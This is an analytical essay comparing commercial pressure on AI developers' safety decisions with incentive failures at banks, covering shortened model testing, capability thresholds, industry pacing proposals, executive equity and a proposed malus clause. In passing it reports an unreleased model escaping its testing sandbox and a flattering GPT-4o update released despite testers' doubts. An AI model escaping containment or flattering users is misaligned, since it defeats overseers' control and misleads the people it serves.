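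OpenAI replied to the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. This could be true, since a company that has already built its tests can run them on the next model far faster, and the number of days doesn't show how many tests ran or how well. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Automated tests check for problems their designers have thought of, and people find the others by spending time with the model. More time would not necessarily have helped in April 2025, though, when testers noticed the fault in GPT-4o and executives released the model anyway.

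Two companies reportedly slowed down in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test models. Anthropic has paused the launch of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). A pause does not necessarily mean longer testing, and neither company has published how long it tested each model, which would show whether the testing periods that shrank in 2025 have grown again.

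The public record on Google DeepMind and xAI is mostly about documentation. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model card, which describes the developer's tests. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a card in August. These dates don't show how long either company spent on testing. Even less is known about how long Meta tests its models.

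### Managing to the threshold

Managers at Wells Fargo treated the 87.5% minimum for funded accounts as permission to leave the rest empty. A capability threshold in a safety framework creates a similar temptation. Suppose a new model is close to a threshold that would require its developer to add expensive safeguards. Customers pay for capability, so the developer has less reason to keep the model weak than to find that a strong model is still below the threshold. It could make little effort to draw out the model's abilities in testing, interpret a doubtful result as a pass, or rewrite the requirement shortly before it applies. People who want to launch and have room for judgement could do any of these without lying.

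Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects the pressure to continue AI development to distort safety decisions even with outside checks. He considers a system in which a company must convince independent auditors that a model will neither cause harm nor escape human control. He writes that nobody currently knows how to make that case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would fall back on unprincipled judgements, which the pressure would influence. Companies would then continue dangerously with the auditors' approval. This is a forecast, and Westover argues for a different kind of limit, but the mechanism is plausible and familiar from banks.

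The evidence on what developers have done is mixed. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, saying it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for them. This was the opposite of managing to the threshold. About a week earlier, however, Anthropic had amended its framework so that the matching security standard no longer had to hold against the most sophisticated insiders. The company may have had good reasons, since stopping such people is extremely hard, but a bank that loosened a limit a week before reaching it would have had to explain the change to its supervisor.

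OpenAI has also disclosed an inconvenient finding early. In August 2026, with only preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability, it reported the finding in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, together with plans for stronger monitoring and security. However, announcing a dangerous capability also advertises a powerful model, whereas a bank doesn't attract customers by announcing that a tenth of its new accounts are empty. A developer might therefore be candid about crossing a threshold and much less candid about whether the safeguards it then adds are good enough. Judging that requires knowing who approves a release and what they see beforehand.

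### Are rivals the real cause?

Many people inside these companies would say that usage goals and launch dates are symptoms of pressure from other developers. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for a deliberate slowdown.

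Developers have written this reasoning into their safety frameworks. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that the risks have actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. A footnote in Anthropic's framework allowed something similar, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause training whenever its safeguards were not ready. It argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while others went ahead.

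Each company's reasoning is sensible on its own. But if they all reason this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone, though under OpenAI's last condition the others would stay slightly above it. The useful part of OpenAI's clause is the public admission, which at least lets outsiders see the standard fall.

But competition can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic competed with OpenAI for years while using a sycophancy test that OpenAI lacked, though the comparison is imperfect because Anthropic sells mostly to businesses and has less reason to court daily users. Two of Wells Fargo's rivals had also reformed their incentive schemes with good results. Competition gave OpenAI a reason to want more people using ChatGPT in October 2025, but it didn't require managers to express this as a goal for daily users. Nor had it determined which tests could block a launch in April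 of that year.

The companies also compete with each other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic pushes others to race by racing to lead on safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices spread because recruits and customers reward them, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives worsen the risks, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one.

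### What a six-week delay cost

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) said that the AI industry had to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. He committed Anthropic to only one step without its rivals, which was to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. He compared them to bank supervisors who work inside banks. He said that limits on the rate of progress would need the whole industry, and that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

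On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had unilaterally postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted it, and Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to projects such as alignment. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

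Amodei called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build the technology first, because it has benefits, and because he believes developers can build it safely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him describing six weeks as very substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

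Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models how fast AI will advance, estimated a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two or three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought the model slightly underestimated the delay. The delay is short because Anthropic continues its other research and development. In the same model, the 14-day wait causes a longer delay because it applies again to each new system. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence. They explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

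| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, adopted throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
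| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

These are medians of wide distributions, and because all of them come from one group's model, the agreement between the two sets of authors adds little. Even if the setback is small, the delay still served a purpose, because it was meant to give security and alignment staff more time, and they got the full six weeks. But if a six-week delay sets a developer back by only days, slowing down alone does less competitive harm than developers usually suggest, and the delay is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a large loss. Amodei could answer that a model released six weeks late loses sales however quickly the research catches up.

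Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's delay in training its latest model. The company's shares, listed on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day the delay was announced, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, since the price may have moved for other reasons. Still, if shareholders were forcing developers to hurry, a fall would have been more likely.

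### Agreeing to slow down together

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported OpenAI's argument that shared rules are necessary so that cautious companies are not left behind. As an example, OpenAI cited its September pause in training and testing its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost". To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this measure a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's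 chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Banks faced a similar problem after the 2008 crisis. Many bankers accepted that large immediate bonuses had encouraged reckless bets, but a bank that changed its bonuses alone risked losing its best traders to one that didn't. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies, issued common standards on pay, so no bank had to change first. The leaders of the G20 countries endorsed the standards, which called for large banks to hold back a substantial share of senior staff's bonuses for several years and pay part of them in shares.

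The standards worked only in part. They were not law, so each country wrote its own rules. The European Union went beyond them in 2014 by capping bonuses, while American regulators proposed a detailed rule in 2011 and another in 2016 but finished neither. Even so, the banks had several advantages over AI developers. Governments wrote the standards, so banks did not have to fear that agreeing with competitors would break competition law. China belonged to the group that adopted them, whereas OpenAI's proposal is addressed to other developers and Amodei leaves agreement with authoritarian governments to the last of his three steps. Supervisors could also check compliance by reading a bank's pay records. AI developers train models on their own computers, and outsiders can't easily tell how large a training run was or what the company learned from it.

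Embedded evaluators would help with that problem if every developer had them, and Amodei regards them as the key to verifying any agreement on pace. Anthropic has begun working with some, but it chose to invite them and could end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

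## Bonuses, shares, deferral and clawback

A Wells Fargo banker earned about $2 for each extra sale, and fear of dismissal seems to have driven misconduct more than the money did. At an AI developer, by contrast, an engineer may own shares worth millions of dollars, and a founder may own shares worth billions. Whether this wealth distorts safety decisions depends on what people must do to earn it, how soon they can turn it into cash, and whether anyone can take it back.

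### How a bonus moves effort between tasks

Employers often pay a fixed wage even when they could measure part of what their staff produce. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this by pointing out that a bonus for one task can pull effort away from the others. Teachers paid for test scores, for example, have a reason to drill the tested skills and neglect creative thinking, which is much harder to measure.

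A small version of their model shows how abrupt the effect can be. An engineer splits her effort between shipping features (*s*) and testing them (*t*). The company pays her a bonus *b* for each unit of shipping. It can't measure testing well enough to pay for it, but she cares about testing and gets a personal value *v* from each unit. Effort is tiring, and it costs her half the square of the total. She therefore chooses *s* and *t* to maximise

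*bs* + *vt* − ½(*s* + *t*)²

Both tasks are equally tiring, so she puts all her effort into whichever gives her more per unit, and stops when the effort of another unit would outweigh the gain. If *v* is 2, she does 2 units of testing and ships nothing when the bonus is 1, but ships 3 units and tests nothing when the bonus is 3.

From her manager's point of view, the bigger bonus worked. Her effort on shipping rose from 0 to 3, and her total effort rose by half. Her manager didn't see that her effort on testing fell from 2 to 0, because nobody was measuring it.

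Real people don't switch so completely. If she valued the first hours of testing highly and later hours less, a rising bonus would reduce her testing gradually. Some testing, such as an automated test suite, may also let her release features faster, and in the model a bonus for one task encourages the other when doing one makes the other easier. The danger is greatest for tests that only slow a launch down, such as letting experienced people probe an AI model for weeks without a script.

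Holmstrom and Milgrom's own result is more extreme. They assume that a worker will willingly put in a certain amount of effort for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how she divides it between tasks, so she follows her employer's wishes. Any bonus on the measured task, however small, ends her indifference, and she puts no effort into the unmeasured one. If the work is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract contains no bonus. They use this to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing on time. A homeowner can easily check the completion date, but not the builder's attention to detail.

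In the model, an employer can either weaken the bonus, which makes the neglected task relatively more attractive, or split the work so that one person does the measurable part for a strong bonus and another does the rest for a fixed wage. For an AI developer, splitting the work means paying testers a salary with no reward for launching. But this achieves little if the people with the launch bonus decide how much time the testers get.

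### What happened when banks paid for volume

Hayne's royal commission in Australia found many pay schemes that rewarded the wrong thing, and mortgage brokers' commissions were a clear example. Lenders paid brokers a percentage of each loan at the start, plus a smaller "trail" commission every year until the borrower repaid it. A broker therefore earned more by arranging a larger loan. Hayne recommended that borrowers pay the broker instead. The government agreed to ban trail commissions on new loans, then dropped the plan in 2019 after brokers campaigned against it.

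Hayne told banks to review at least once a year whether the pay of front-line staff reflected how they did their work as well as what they sold, but he did not recommend abolishing their bonuses. His case studies can't show how much difference pay made, but two experiments on bank loan officers come much closer.

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper paid experienced loan officers in India to assess real loan applications in a controlled setting. The officers made 14,675 decisions under pay schemes that the researchers assigned.

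| Scheme | What earned the officer money | Profit per loan, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Each approved loan | Lower, by up to 5% of the median loan |
| Baseline | Approved loans that performed well | n/a |
| High-powered | Loans that performed well, with a penalty for defaults | Higher, by up to 3.5% of the median loan |

Officers on volume pay approved more loans, of lower average quality. They did not approve every application, which suggests that they also cared about their reputations. They also gave loans better risk ratings, by up to 0.3 standard deviations, regardless of the loans' quality. This is probably the most worrying result for an AI developer. Executives who used these ratings to check the scheme might have concluded that it produced safer loans. Similarly, an evaluator with a stake in a launch could sincerely find a borderline test result reassuring.

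When the researchers also delayed some payments by three months, officers on high-powered pay put 5% to 14% less effort into screening, depending on the measure, and the quality of their loans fell a little. But the delay also reduced the damage from volume pay. So deferral on its own mostly weakens the incentive it is attached to, which helps only if that incentive was a bad one.

In the experiment, the officers' own bank wasn't relying on their decisions, so they probably worried less about their careers than they would at work. They also only screened applications and didn't have to find customers. This was meant to rule out competition between tasks, so the study supports the general claim that pay changes judgement but does not test Holmstrom and Milgrom's mechanism.

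As a test, a large bank moved some of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on loan volume, to encourage them to look for new customers. Agarwal and Ben-David (2018), in *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information*, found that these officers made 31% more loans, that the loans were 15% larger, and that the default rate rose by 24%. They estimated the effects by comparing the change in these officers' lending with the change among colleagues who stayed on salary. In an earlier draft, *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (2012), they estimated that the number and size of loans each rose by 19%, so the exact figures depend on choices in the analysis.

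On paper, the approved loans looked no riskier than before. The officers relied more on hard information, such as figures in the application, and less on the impressions a careful officer forms. The bank's statistical model for predicting defaults then stopped working. A developer's safety tests could fail in the same way. Test scores may predict trouble reasonably well while staff also act on their unease, but predict it badly once pay leads staff to act on the scores alone. OpenAI's testers felt such unease about the flattering GPT-4o update, and executives overrode it.

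### Executives with a lot to lose

A common defence of paying executives in shares is that they lose money alongside everyone else when things go wrong. The financial crisis was a good test of this. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) studied nearly 100 large US banks and found that chief executives generally did not sell their shares ahead of the crisis and lost about $30 million on average. Banks whose chief executives' interests were closer to shareholders' did no better in the crisis, and there was some evidence that they did worse.

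*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) examines the pay of the top five executives at each of two failed investment banks, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. Between 2000 and 2008, these executives received about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman from cash bonuses and share sales. This was far more than their shares had been worth in 2000, so they made large gains overall even though their remaining shares became nearly worthless.

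These findings are compatible, because Fahlenbrach and Stulz asked what executives lost once the crisis hit, whereas Bebchuk and colleagues added up what they had already taken home. They disagree more about motive. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that executives probably took the risks because they thought the bets were good for shareholders, since they would otherwise have sold their shares. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that the chance to cash out along the way gave executives a reason to accept excessive risk. Two banks are a small sample and were among the worst cases, but neither study gives much support to the idea that a large shareholding makes executives careful.

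### When does deferral deter?

Regulators responded to the crisis mostly by trying to extend the time in which banks could withhold or recover bonuses. Deferral means paying part of a bonus years later. Malus means reducing or cancelling the deferred part before the bank pays it, and clawback means recovering money already paid. Any of them deters a manager only if her expected loss exceeds her gain, or *p* × *L* > *G*, where *G* is what she gains from cutting a corner, *L* is what the company can take from her, and *p* is the chance that it finds out and acts in time.

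Suppose a manager raises her bonus from $1 million to $1.5 million by skipping a check, so *G* is $500,000. The table shows her expected loss if the company has a 5% or 10% chance each year of catching and penalising her.

| Rule | Pay within reach | Expected loss at 5% a year | Expected loss at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus paid at once, no recovery | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Half held back for three years | $750,000 | $107,000 | $203,000 |
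| Half held back for seven years | $750,000 | $226,000 | $391,000 |
| Whole bonus recoverable for seven years | $1.5 million | $452,000 | $783,000 |

Skipping the check loses her money on average only under the strictest rule combined with the better detection rate. The table overstates how well deferral deters her, because banks usually release deferred pay in yearly instalments and most people care less about a loss several years away. It also leaves out a further deterrent, which is that she might lose her job and reputation. Even so, a company that rarely looks for misconduct can't make up for it with a modest amount of deferred pay.

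Wells Fargo's board imposed a severe penalty when it cut or took back more than $180 million of pay. According to Wells Fargo, Stumpf lost about $69 million, made up of $41 million in shares he hadn't yet earned and $28 million from earlier awards. Tolstedt lost about $67 million, made up of $19 million in unearned shares and $47 million in options she had already earned. So roughly $60 million of their combined losses was malus and $75 million was clawback.

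These were among the largest such penalties in corporate history, but they probably deterred little of the misconduct they punished. The directors acted in 2016 and 2017, once the scandal was public, although the bank's investigators had been counting cases of faked sales since 2000. An executive setting sales goals in 2010 had no reason to expect such a penalty. Tolstedt's options were also easier to recover than cash, since the bank only had to cancel them. Becht, Bolton and Roell (2026) point out in *Bank Governance* that recovering money already paid is slow, legally difficult and often unsuccessful.

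### Rules on bankers' bonuses

The European Union's cap, which took effect in 2014, limited a banker's bonus to the size of their salary, or twice that if shareholders agreed. Banks responded by raising fixed pay. A smaller bonus gives a trader less to gain from a reckless bet but also leaves the bank with less to take away, because it can't cut a salary it has already paid. The cap therefore lowers both *G* and *L*. British regulators had always disliked it for this reason, and they abolished it in October 2023, after the UK had left the EU. Goldman Sachs then allowed bonuses of up to 25 times fixed pay for its top staff in London.

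The UK had also gone further than most countries on deferral. Senior managers at banks had to wait up to seven years to receive a full bonus, and got none of the deferred part until the third year. In October 2025 regulators cut the wait to four years and allowed payments from the first year, partly because the longer period made it harder for British banks to recruit. In the example above, this change lowers the manager's expected loss from $226,000 to $139,000 at the 5% detection rate. Regulators can still make banks claw back pay after the four years, which limits the effect of the change.

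The unfinished American rule stems from Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled US financial regulation. It required regulators to ban, by May 2011, pay that encourages inappropriate risks. The 2016 proposal would have made the largest banks defer 60% of senior executives' bonuses for about four years, but the agencies that had to agree on it never did. In 2024 a member of Congress asked Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, whether he would commit to finishing the rule. According to Becht and colleagues, he replied, "I would like to understand the problem we're solving."

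Silicon Valley Bank, which had failed a year earlier, was one answer to Powell. Public Citizen's *Submission to Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs Committee* (2023), a letter to the US Senate from a consumer advocacy group, reports that the bank paid its chief executive a bonus of three times his salary, based on return on equity. In 2022, as interest rates rose, the bank propped up its reported profit by ending hedges against rising rates. The chief executive netted about $2.3 million from selling shares in the weeks before the collapse. Public Citizen argues that if all the senior executives had stood to lose deferred bonuses, one of them might have insisted on a change of course. That is plausible, but Credit Suisse had deferral and clawback, and it failed in the same month.

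### When shareholders want the risk

Becht and colleagues think regulators made things worse by having executives paid in deferred shares. A bank borrows about ten dollars for every dollar of its owners' money, so its shareholders can gain from a bet that loses money on average. Most reformers assumed that managers had taken risks that harmed shareholders, so they tried to align the two groups' interests.

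In one example, a bank has assets of $30 and owes its creditors $30, so its shares are worth nothing. It can spend $10 on a project that has a 10% chance of returning $80 and a 90% chance of returning nothing. If the project succeeds, the bank has $100, of which the creditors get $30 and the shareholders get $70. If it fails, the creditors get the remaining $20. On average, the shareholders gain $7 and the creditors lose $9, a net loss of $2. An executive who owns shares still gains on average from going ahead, even if she has to wait five years to sell them.

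Becht and colleagues' main evidence is Credit Suisse. In 2017, 40% of its shareholders opposed the bank's pay report. The board then changed executives' targets, replacing measures of the bank's capital (its cushion against losses) with measures of return to shareholders, and raised the number of shares the chief executive had to hold from 350,000 to 500,000. Opposition fell below 20%. Over ten years the bank paid more than 33 billion Swiss francs in bonuses and lost 2.1 billion overall. When it collapsed in 2023, holders of its riskiest bonds lost $17 billion, while shareholders still got something. Becht and colleagues therefore propose paying executives partly in bonds of this kind, which become worthless if the bank fails.

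I find the argument convincing as a criticism of shares, but less so as an explanation of Credit Suisse.

The theory predicts gambles with a large upside, but lending to Archegos earned the bank ordinary fees and exposed it to a $5.5 billion loss. That was a bad bet for shareholders as well as creditors, and looks more like incompetence than risk-shifting. Becht and colleagues also acknowledge that some supervisors consider the pay reforms, though imperfect, useful for intervening in particular cases. The best support for the theory comes from American savings banks in the 1980s, when those without shareholders took much less risk than those with them.

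AI developers are financed differently from banks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Its lenders therefore currently face little risk. But the company has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes some of the borrowing behind that spending.

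The general public is the closer parallel to a bank's creditors. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion can release a model that has a 99% chance of adding $10 billion to its value, and a 1% chance of destroying the company and doing $2 trillion of damage to other people. Shareholders gain $8.9 billion on average, because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. Everyone else loses $20 billion on average. Creditors at least chose to lend and receive interest. The probabilities are invented, but the asymmetry exists for any harm larger than the company's value.

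### Pay at AI developers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received $18 million from the company for 2025, mostly in shares and options, according to *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026). His sister Daniela, the company's president, received $16.4 million. The company doubled each of their salaries to $1.4 million in July, and its board promised them more shares this year. Some of these shares depend on their staying at the company and some on its stock market listing, and neither condition is related to safety.

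Amodei's annual pay has almost no bearing on his incentives. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) put his net worth at $15.5 billion in August. If most of that is Anthropic stock, a 1% change in the share price changes his wealth by about $150 million, more than eight times his pay for 2025. A bank-style rule that deferred his bonus would have no noticeable effect.

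He and the other six co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. This weakens the personal motive, since they would keep only a fifth of any gain. But someone who wants to give billions to causes he believes in may care about the share price as much as someone who wants to spend the money on himself. Founders can also keep influence over shares they give away. According to Rijo, Amodei votes the shares that two charities hold.

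Anthropic's staff also have a lot of money at stake. The company had more than 2,500 employees in August, and advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for experienced software engineers, with shares on top. Woo reported in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that charities were already courting AI employees who expected to cash out. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before listing, says that existing shareholders would sell shares alongside the company. The employees' wealth also matters for control of the company. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the company's trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest.

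Anthropic's leaders seem to be worried about this. Fore relays a report that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote anonymously that he told them he would not be happy. The question may screen out a few people, but most applicants can guess the preferred answer, and some pay coaches thousands of dollars to prepare. The Indian experiment also suggests a limit to what hiring can do. Some loan officers were more conscientious than others, but personality made little difference to how strongly they responded to money.

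Less is public about the other developers. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Earlier that year Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive said he was exaggerating how common such offers were. When SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed, thousands of its current and former employees became millionaires, and about 400 of them had stakes worth more than $100 million. Google DeepMind and Meta staff hold shares in Alphabet and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising, so one model launch should affect their wealth less than it would at Anthropic or OpenAI. This inference would not hold for a manager whose promotion depends on the launch.

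Shares can't be the only source of commercial pressure. Altman had no direct stake in OpenAI in April 2025, when the company released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, but the company still needed users and investors. Anthropic faces a similar pressure, since Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. If a long pause made Anthropic miss such a target, the cost would fall on the whole company, including people who own no shares.

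AI developers seem to lack pay rules that would punish a bad safety decision. The 2010 law behind the unfinished bonus rule also led to stock exchange rules that require listed companies, including Alphabet and Meta, to recover executives' incentive pay if it was based on accounts that turn out to be wrong. No developer appears to have published an equivalent rule for releasing a model without proper testing.

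Microsoft, which sells AI services and trains its own models, has come closest. After hackers broke into its systems, it said in 2024 that a third of the individual performance part of senior leaders' bonuses would depend on cybersecurity. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, also asked the board to cut his cash bonus, and he received about $5 million instead of nearly $11 million. His total pay that year was still $79 million, which gives an idea of how small such adjustments usually are.

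### Should safety staff own shares?

The argument for giving safety staff shares is that a serious accident would hurt the company, so shareholders have a reason to prevent one. Unlike a launch bonus, shares also reward the company's long-term success.

Delaying a release has a definite cost for employees who hold shares and an uncertain benefit. A safety researcher with $5 million in shares might be deciding whether to recommend a delay that would lower the company's value by 2%, costing her $100,000. An accident would halve the company's value, costing her $2.5 million. She gains financially from the delay only if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than four percentage points. If it lowers the chance by one point, the delay costs her $75,000 on average, even if the accident would also have killed people.

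The size of her holding doesn't affect the four-point threshold, because the cost and the benefit are both proportional to it. A larger holding only makes the temptation stronger. Many safety researchers would recommend the delay anyway, since they took the job because they worry about accidents. But that would go against their financial interest, and a company shouldn't design the job that way.

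Companies can also use shares to keep people quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees' equity at risk if they criticised the company.

Paying safety staff less would be the wrong response. Becht and colleagues describe a study by Ellul and Yerramilli of the 72 largest US bank holding companies, which scored each bank on the strength of its risk management. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans and did better during it. The most informative part of the score was the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's, which averaged only 31%. Pay probably didn't cause all of the difference, since a bank that values caution will both pay its risk officer well and lend carefully. Still, an underpaid safety team is likely to have little standing in an argument with a product team.

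A better arrangement would be to pay safety staff as much as their colleagues but in a different form. A developer could give them cash or a diversified fund instead of its own shares, or let them sell their shares early and on a fixed schedule. Some would object because they would miss the gains if the company did very well, but the company could offer a larger sum to make up for it. The form of pay matters most for the few people who can stop a release, and much less for alignment researchers who have no say in launches.

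### A malus clause for safety decisions

Shares may tempt executives to hurry, but they also give a company something large to take away. An executive with $50 million in shares who rushes a launch might gain 2%, or $1 million. If the company could cancel half of her shares for five years afterwards, and had a 5% chance each year of finding out and acting, her expected loss would be about $5.7 million. Even poor detection would then be enough, which was not true of the bank manager with a $1.5 million bonus. A clause that did this would need terms like these:

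1. **People.** It covers everyone who can approve, hurry or block a release, including the chief executive and the heads of research, product and safety.
2. **Pay.** The company holds half of each person's shares for five years after they would otherwise be free to sell. Until then, nobody may sell, borrow against or hedge them.
3. **Triggers.** A person loses shares for releasing a model, or putting it to use internally, without the tests that the safety framework required 90 days earlier. The same applies to hiding or altering a test result, misleading the board or an authority, and punishing someone who raised a concern.
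4. **Protected conduct.** Nobody loses shares for delaying a launch, reporting that a model has crossed a threshold, or making a decision that followed the framework and turned out badly.
5. **Decision.** Directors who own no shares decide, within 90 days of an investigation's findings. The default is to cancel all the shares held back, and the directors must publish their reasons for cancelling fewer.
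6. **Proceeds.** The value goes to people whom the model harmed or to outside safety research, so that other shareholders don't profit.
7. **Departure.** The clause still applies after someone leaves, and it may not restrict what they say about the company.

The triggers are the hardest part. A clause that punished bad outcomes would give executives a reason to hide them, and serious harm may take years to appear or never be traced to a particular model. Punishing breaches of procedure is more practical, but it gives executives a reason to write weaker procedures, so the third term refers to the framework as it stood 90 days earlier. Anthropic amended its security standard about a week before it would have applied to Claude Opus 4, and a clause tied to the current version would not have covered that change. Ninety days is a guess, and an executive who planned further ahead could still avoid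 the penalty by weakening the framework earlier.

The default in the fifth term comes from Public Citizen's criticism of the 2016 American proposal, which left the decision to each bank's board. Boards tend to be reluctant to punish the executives they work with, and Wells Fargo's directors acted only after the authorities had. A fully automatic penalty would be too blunt, though, because it would treat an honest mistake in test paperwork the same as a forged result.

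Competition for staff could also make the clause ineffective. When a bank cancels a departing banker's deferred bonus, the new employer often replaces it. UK regulators tried to prevent this from 2017 by letting the old bank ask the new one to reduce the replacement award. AI developers poach from one another at least as aggressively as banks do, and no regulator makes them apply each other's penalties. A company acting alone could adopt the clause for executives who are unlikely to leave, but would struggle to impose it on researchers whom rivals want to hire.

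Founders are a separate difficulty because they already own their shares outright, and California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, restricts employers from taking back pay that staff have earned. A company could attach the clawback clause to new grants, but it would need the founders' consent to apply it to existing shares. Anthropic's founders have already agreed to give away most of their shares, so they could presumably agree to make some of them subject to clawback first.

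## Risk functions that could not stop the business

A malus clause punishes a bad decision afterwards. Banks also employ people to stop such decisions beforehand. Wells Fargo had more than 5,000 risk staff inside its business divisions, JPMorgan had several overlapping limits on the portfolio that lost it $6.2 billion, and Credit Suisse's systems flagged the client that cost it $5.5 billion. In each case the business carried on. The reasons differed, so a remedy that would have helped one bank might have done little for another.

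### Risk officers who worked for the business

The saying at Wells Fargo was "run it like you own it". Each division head controlled the business and the staff who checked its risks and handled its personnel matters. Executives credited this arrangement with bringing the bank through the 2008 crisis relatively unscathed. A decent argument for it is that the people who run a business know most about its risks, and a distant risk department can annoy them without learning much.

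Risk officers answered to the people they watched, which weakened their oversight. Claudia Russ Anderson, the branch division's risk officer, reported to Tolstedt. She had only a "dotted line" to the bank's central risk staff, a secondary reporting relationship that gave them little control. Her dotted-line superior until 2013 asked the divisions' risk officers for regular reports, with limited success. Wells Fargo's directors found that Tolstedt and Russ Anderson had worked to keep problems inside the division, probably to fix them on their own terms rather than to let the misconduct continue.

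Michael Loughlin, the bank's chief risk officer, could not order a division to do anything, whereas a credit officer can refuse a loan. He could only persuade, or take a problem to a committee of senior executives, the chief executive or the board. In 2012, after Lisa Stevens complained to him about the sales goals, he called the branch division before the committee and sent Raphaelson questions in advance, including how managers knew that customers benefited from what they bought. Loughlin and most of the committee found the presentation unsatisfactory. Tolstedt later phoned Stevens and told her to stop talking to Loughlin and to "toe the line". In October, with no power to require a change, Loughlin wrote to Raphaelson suggesting that the bank could set goals for revenue instead of products sold, and added that he was "just thinking out loud".

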